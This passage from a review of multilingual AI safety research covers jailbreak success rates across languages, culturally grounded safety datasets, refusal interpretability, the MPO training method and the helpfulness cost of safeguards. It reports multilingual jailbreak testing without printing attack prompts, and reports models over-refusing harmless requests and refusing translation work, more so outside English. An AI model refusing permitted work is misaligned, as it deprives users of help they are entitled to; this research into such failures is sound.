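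One possible explanation is that Grok did not understand the prompts in low-resource languages and so gave useless answers that counted as safe. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this and found them in only 2.2% of answers. Correcting for those answers changed Grok's failure rates by less than one percentage point.

Another possible explanation is that MultiJail's prompts work best in English because they were written in English. Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with prompts from XSafety, the benchmark behind the survey's table, which come mostly from Chinese. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations. The reversal is therefore not unique to MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

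Zhang and colleagues cannot say what causes it. The Aya results suggested that English is safer only where developers have made it so. That could help explain Grok's results, since it had weak safeguards overall, but not those of DeepSeek, which was among the safest models.

The amount of data in a language still matters in these results. When a configuration answered the same prompt repeatedly, its answers varied more in low-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts the researchers analysed were harder than the language's general difficulty would predict, as were 34% in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, which is also low-resource. The amount of data is thus a poor guide to how safe a particular model will be in a language. A tester looking for a model's worst case cannot just pick the language with the least data, and should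 not leave out English.

The study also had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 translated prompts from MultiJail, and they found noticeable problems in 11%. In Bengali, for example, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and only 43% of the answers counted as safe. *Translating Safety* had warned that garbled prompts can make a model look safer than it is, but here a mistranslation seems to have made models look less safe. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the extra difficulty of prompts, so it does not account for the overall pattern.

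GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and refusing to answer it counts as safe.

### What developers report

In 2025, the survey found that only five of 24 developers' reports described multilingual safety work. OpenAI says in its report on GPT-5, an earlier model, that its test sets for disallowed content cover multiple languages. This is useful, but users need the results for their own language.

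The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026), wrote in a July 2026 brief that safety training is rare outside English and, where it does happen, limited to a handful of high-resource languages. The brief gives no count of models or companies to support this, but the members are well placed to know.

The Forum goes further than the survey on reporting. It calls for separate results for each language, and where relevant for each dialect or script, along with the type of harm, the testing method and how much graders disagreed. It warns against relying on a single combined score or solely on machine-translated English prompts. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure in Hindi might come from the model or from a filter around it, and the two need different fixes.

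The brief is about help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where testing outside English is especially difficult. Graders need both technical expertise and native fluency, and few people have both. Each additional translator or translation service could leak dangerous material, and export controls may limit who can see the prompts. Testers also want to know how much a model adds to what someone could find without it. A web search in Swahili may turn up far less than one in English, so the Forum wants a separate baseline for each language.

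## Can safety training be made to work across languages?

The survey's other two proposals are about training. One is to generate safety data that reflects local cultures, and the other is to find out why safety training in one language does or does not protect people who use another. Yong and colleagues did not test either proposal.

### Generating data from local principles

The first proposal adapts constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 in which a model corrects its own writing according to written principles. In the survey's version, a model first writes a harmful text. It then criticises the text against human-written principles that describe what is harmful in a particular culture, and rewrites it, over several rounds if necessary. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair, which a method such as DPO can use to train a model to favour the rewrite. The process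 can also start from a harmless text and produce a harmful one to pair with it.

In an invented example, someone asks in Chinese for a birthday present for their grandmother, and the model suggests a clock. One of the principles is that presents should not evoke death. The model then writes that "giving a clock" sounds like a Chinese phrase for attending to a dying relative, and suggests a scarf instead. In the resulting preference pair, the scarf answer is preferred and the clock answer is rejected. Translated English data would probably not include such a pair, because a clock is an ordinary present in English-speaking countries.

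Yong and colleagues list three things the method needs. The first is a set of principles, which they want linguists and cultural anthropologists to write with AI researchers. The second is a model that can understand the principles and write well in the language. The third is a review of both the principles and the generated texts by native speakers and cultural experts. In the example, a native speaker might notice that the model had started to avoid the subject of clocks altogether.

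The need for a capable model is hardest to meet in low-resource languages, where a model that writes badly will probably also miss problems in its own text. People who share a language may also disagree about what is harmful, and the proposal has no way to settle such disagreements.

### Translating safety data

The survey's second route starts with English safety data and a machine translation of it. The model then criticises and revises the translation, looking for nuances it lost or harm it introduced. Yong and colleagues warn that machine translation often loses culture-specific harms and can add biases such as gender stereotypes. But this route can draw on decades of research, including work on adapting health questionnaires for other cultures, and one study they cite adapted one for Yoruba speakers.

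Revision can repair a mistranslated insult, but it cannot easily supply one, such as "banana", that the English data never contained.

Several large projects have used translation to produce safety training data. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages to train a moderation filter, a separate model that checks users' requests and a chatbot's answers. They machine-translated 1.47 million of the examples (77%) from an English dataset and took the rest from real conversations with chatbots. AI models labelled the English examples as safe or harmful, and the translations kept those labels. A phrase that is harmless in English but offensive when translated into Thai would therefore be marked as safe in the Thai data.

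Native or proficient speakers rated a sample of the translations at 81 out of 100 on average. They also labelled each sampled text as safe or harmful in both English and translation, and the majority labels for the two versions nearly always matched. This is good evidence that the translations kept the original meaning. But the speakers often disagreed about what was harmful (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.46).

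Removing poor translations helped one of the two models that Kumar and colleagues tested and hurt the other. Real conversations were surprisingly useful. On two groups of outside benchmarks, the two larger filters did at least as well when trained only on real conversations as when trained only on translations, although there were less than a third as many real examples. The filters trained on real conversations did much worse on the project's own test, but that test consists of translations. These results favour collecting text that people wrote in each language, at least where enough of it exists.

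In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to add the missing cultural element automatically. They started with an English safety dataset and used one language model to pick out examples tied to a particular culture. A second model rewrote these in English for each target culture, changing names, places, idioms, food, clothing and festivals but keeping the theme and intent. Google Translate then produced versions in eight languages. The finished dataset has 386,661 examples, including the English ones, and uses the original's categories of harm.

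After the rewriting, four AI models voted on whether each example was safe or harmful, and the team kept it only if the result matched the original English label. This removes examples that the rewriting damaged, but it also removes any that became harmful when adapted to another culture, which are the kind the survey most strongly recommends collecting. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed categories may miss harms specific to one culture, and that the model doing the rewriting sometimes made only superficial changes or none.

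The cultural rewriting raised the filter's average F1 score on eight tests from 81.69 to 82.78. F1 is higher when a filter catches more harmful texts and flags fewer safe ones. The largest gain, four points, was on PolyGuard's translated prompts. On RTP-LX, a test that people translated and annotated with culturally specific toxicity in mind, the score fell by half a point. The rewriting may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied.

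*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark of 45,000 items in 12 languages, more closely matches the survey's idea of revising translations. Some of its texts were collected in the languages themselves. The team translated the English items, then had a language model estimate the quality of each translation based on the text's purpose. A translated test prompt, for example, has to keep its harmful intent and suit the local setting. If the estimate was too low, a model refined the translation, and human annotators reviewed the results.

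In random samples of 500 items, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. The full process reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. Translation without review is therefore risky in some languages. People also reviewed the output in the full process, so the figures do not show how well a model could do by revising alone. PolyGuard's better ratings came from a set of languages that includes neither Bengali nor Malay.

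Translations by newer models still need checking. For *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test collections into 11 languages in October 2026. They used a reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to draft three sets of translation instructions. They tried each set with five models on 70 Thai items and chose GPT-5-mini, partly for its price. When the output for two of the collections failed automatic checks, they used GPT-4o to translate the English again.

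For those two collections, Al Sahili and colleagues obtained 6,816 of the 6,820 translations they wanted, or 99.94%. This figure measures whether the translations were complete and correctly formatted, and is little evidence that they kept the original meaning. Across all seven collections, 1.2% of the translations that had passed the checks were still in English. An AI judge classified as benign 6.7% of the translated prompts whose English versions it had classified as harmful. Some of these changes are the judge's mistakes, since it agreed with the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. The researchers have not yet had bilingual people check the translations.

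Safety training can make this work harder, because some models refuse to translate harmful text. Joshi and colleagues chose both Google Translate and their rewriting model partly because neither refused. If a team drops whatever its translator refuses, the most dangerous requests may be missing from the translated data.

None of these four projects fully tests the survey's proposal. PolyGuard and CultureGuard trained filters, and the other two produced tests. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* had already trained a chat model on culture-specific preference pairs, but the survey also proposes using principles written for each culture.

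### Does refusal carry over?

No dataset will cover every language, so it matters how well safety training carries over to the languages left out. Yong and colleagues describe a puzzle. According to the papers they cite, training a model to write less toxic or less stereotyped text in one language also works well in others, but training it to refuse harmful requests does not. Yong and Bach co-wrote one of the papers on toxicity.

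The researchers suggest two ways to investigate. The first is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. It could show whether a model fails to detect that a request in Swahili is harmful, or detects the harm but does not refuse. It could also show how much of a model's safety training survives when developers adapt it to a new language.

Among the papers Yong and colleagues cite for the failure of refusal training to transfer is an interpretability study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind *All Languages Matter*). The study covers how several open models represent harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. A model represents a request internally as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The direction from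 the average harmless request to the average harmful one is associated with refusal.

These directions were nearly parallel across languages, and a direction found in one language also influenced refusals in the others. So the models represent refusal in much the same way whatever the language. But they separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, and Wang and colleagues think this is a key reason safeguards fail in other languages. That explanation is incomplete, because two of the three models in which they measured the separation showed a clearer one in Yoruba than in German but refused far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba.

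The study only partly supports the survey's statement. It confirms that protection is uneven, but it examined finished models and did not train any model to refuse in one language and then test it in another. Its main finding even suggests that something about refusal is shared between languages. The ability to refuse may transfer to other languages without the ability to recognise when to refuse. Training a model to avoid toxic text might transfer better because the model does not have to judge each request.

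CultureGuard offers some evidence that the ability to recognise harm can also transfer across languages, at least in a filter. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of the filter on different numbers of languages and tested them on 17. The score for spotting harmful prompts was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve, so a few varied languages provided most of the benefit. The result may not carry over to chat models, which have to answer a text as well as classify it.

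The survey's second suggestion is to use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a particular output. They calculate how the output's probability would change if the example had slightly more or less weight in training, without retraining the model each time. If a model refuses a request in Swahili, researchers could rank the training examples by how much they raised the probability of that refusal. If most of the top examples were English refusals, that would be evidence that safety training transferred from English, while Swahili examples at the top would suggest that the model learned to refuse from Swahili data.

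The same technique could let developers find and remove the documents that make a model less safe when they train it further on a new language. In 2025, Yong and colleagues knew of very little work that traced multilingual safety behaviour back to training examples. The results would be estimates, so researchers would still need to confirm them by retraining a model without the suspected examples.

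### Using English as the target

Some researchers have tried to improve transfer without first solving the puzzle. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use a model's behaviour in its strongest language as a target for the others. MPO stands for multilingual reward gap optimization. The reward gap measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

RG = (1/|s|) log π(s | x) − (1/|u|) log π(u | x)

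Here x is a request, s is a safe answer and u is an unsafe one. π(s | x) is the model's probability of giving the safe answer, and |s| is that answer's length in tokens (word fragments). Dividing by length is necessary because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, and unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals.

In Llama 3.1, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. On a typical token, the model therefore gave the safe answer about 4.9 times the probability of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.04 times in Bengali. Attacks succeeded on 9% of requests in English and 55% in Bengali. Across six languages and three models, a larger gap generally went with fewer successful attacks, though each of these tests used only 100 requests.

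MPO trains the model to minimise the sum of two terms:

L₁ = average of (β·RG_target − RG_English)²

L₂ = average of ‖h − h_original‖²

The first term brings the gap in the target language closer to the English gap, which comes from a frozen copy of the original model and so stays fixed during training. If the scaling factor β were 1, the average Bengali gap of 0.04 would be 1.54 below its target of 1.58. Training would make safe Bengali answers more likely and unsafe ones less likely until the gap reached the target. If the gap went past the target, training would push it back.

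The second term protects the model's abilities in English. It grows as h, the model's internal representation of an English request, moves away from h_original, the frozen copy's representation of the same request.

Zhao and colleagues took 100 English preference pairs and translated them with Google Translate into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, for a total of 700 pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and compared MPO with nine other training methods on the same data. For Qwen2.5, both English and Chinese were the strong languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama and Gemma, with DPO for comparison. MultiJail and AdvBench-X figures are averages over languages, and CSRT mixes several languages within each request.

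| Model | Test | Before training | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MultiJail | 31.9 | 14.7 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | AdvBench-X | 20.9 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | CSRT | 18.1 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | MultiJail | 11.0 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 | AdvBench-X | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 | CSRT | 4.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

MPO had the best average on every test, although other methods beat it in some languages. In Llama 3.1, it reduced the attack success rate on MultiJail from 50% to 12% in Bengali and from 38% to 11% in Swahili, where several other methods raised it. Scores for conversation, general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama's mathematics score outside English rose by about 4.5 points.

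These are large improvements for so little data, but some of the improvement may be in language ability, because the grading counted unrelated answers as successful attacks. A model could lower its score in Swahili partly by learning to give a relevant refusal where it had previously written nonsense.

MPO trains the model on translated pairs in every target language, so it does not show that English refusal training transfers by itself. The method also depends on English being a good target. Zhang and colleagues found that English was the least safe language for some newer models, and in those models MPO would copy a weak standard to the other languages. Even when English is a good target, the model cannot learn from it about harms that the English data leaves out.

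### The cost of safety training

Safety training can also make a model less helpful, and the effect may differ between languages. When Al Sahili and colleagues tested two small open models on their translated prompts, Qwen2.5 refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13% and 24% in the other languages. The other model, Llama 3.1, refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish.

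Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure how much of the lost helpfulness comes from safety training. A model may give worse answers in Thai because its Thai is worse, so they compared each model with a version that had most of its refusal behaviour removed. They gave both versions harmless requests that look dangerous and asked GPT-5-mini which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of comparisons that the modified version wins. Even two equally good versions would each win some comparisons, so the differences between languages matter more than the score in any one language.

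The August 2026 study covered four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters and used 300 requests in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In most models, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. In many languages, it also protected speakers less than it protected English speakers. Yoon and colleagues call this combination a double penalty. In most models, Chinese speakers got almost as much protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness.

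Refusals explained most of the drop in helpfulness only on the hardest of the three sets of requests. On the other two, the safer version usually answered, but its answers tended to be less informative, with fewer practical steps and narrower coverage. Tests that count only over-refusal would miss this decline in answer quality.

The paper's abstract says that non-English users "consistently" lose more helpfulness to safeguards, which is too strong, because in Qwen3 the loss was largest in English. It was 57.4% there, compared with an average of 47.9% for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that often fail to activate outside English, which leaves the model more helpful in other languages but gives their speakers less protection.

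They also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed in only one part of their data. One received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The loss of helpfulness was again largest in English, at 57.9% compared with 41.6% for the same four languages. This supports their way of measuring the loss, since the experiment did not involve removing refusals from a finished model. But it reproduces the exception and not the main finding. The result also suggests that English safety training has a weaker effect in other languages, which is consistent with the survey's puzzle, although the experiment did not measure refusals of harmful requests.

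The AI judge agreed fairly well with three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese (kappa 0.63 to 0.66). Nobody made the same check for Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese.

The same comparison would be useful for MPO. A model scores better on the attack tests when it refuses, and the tests of general ability were not designed to include harmless requests that look dangerous. Comparing a model's answers to such requests before and after MPO would show whether Bengali and Swahili speakers get less helpful answers along with better protection.
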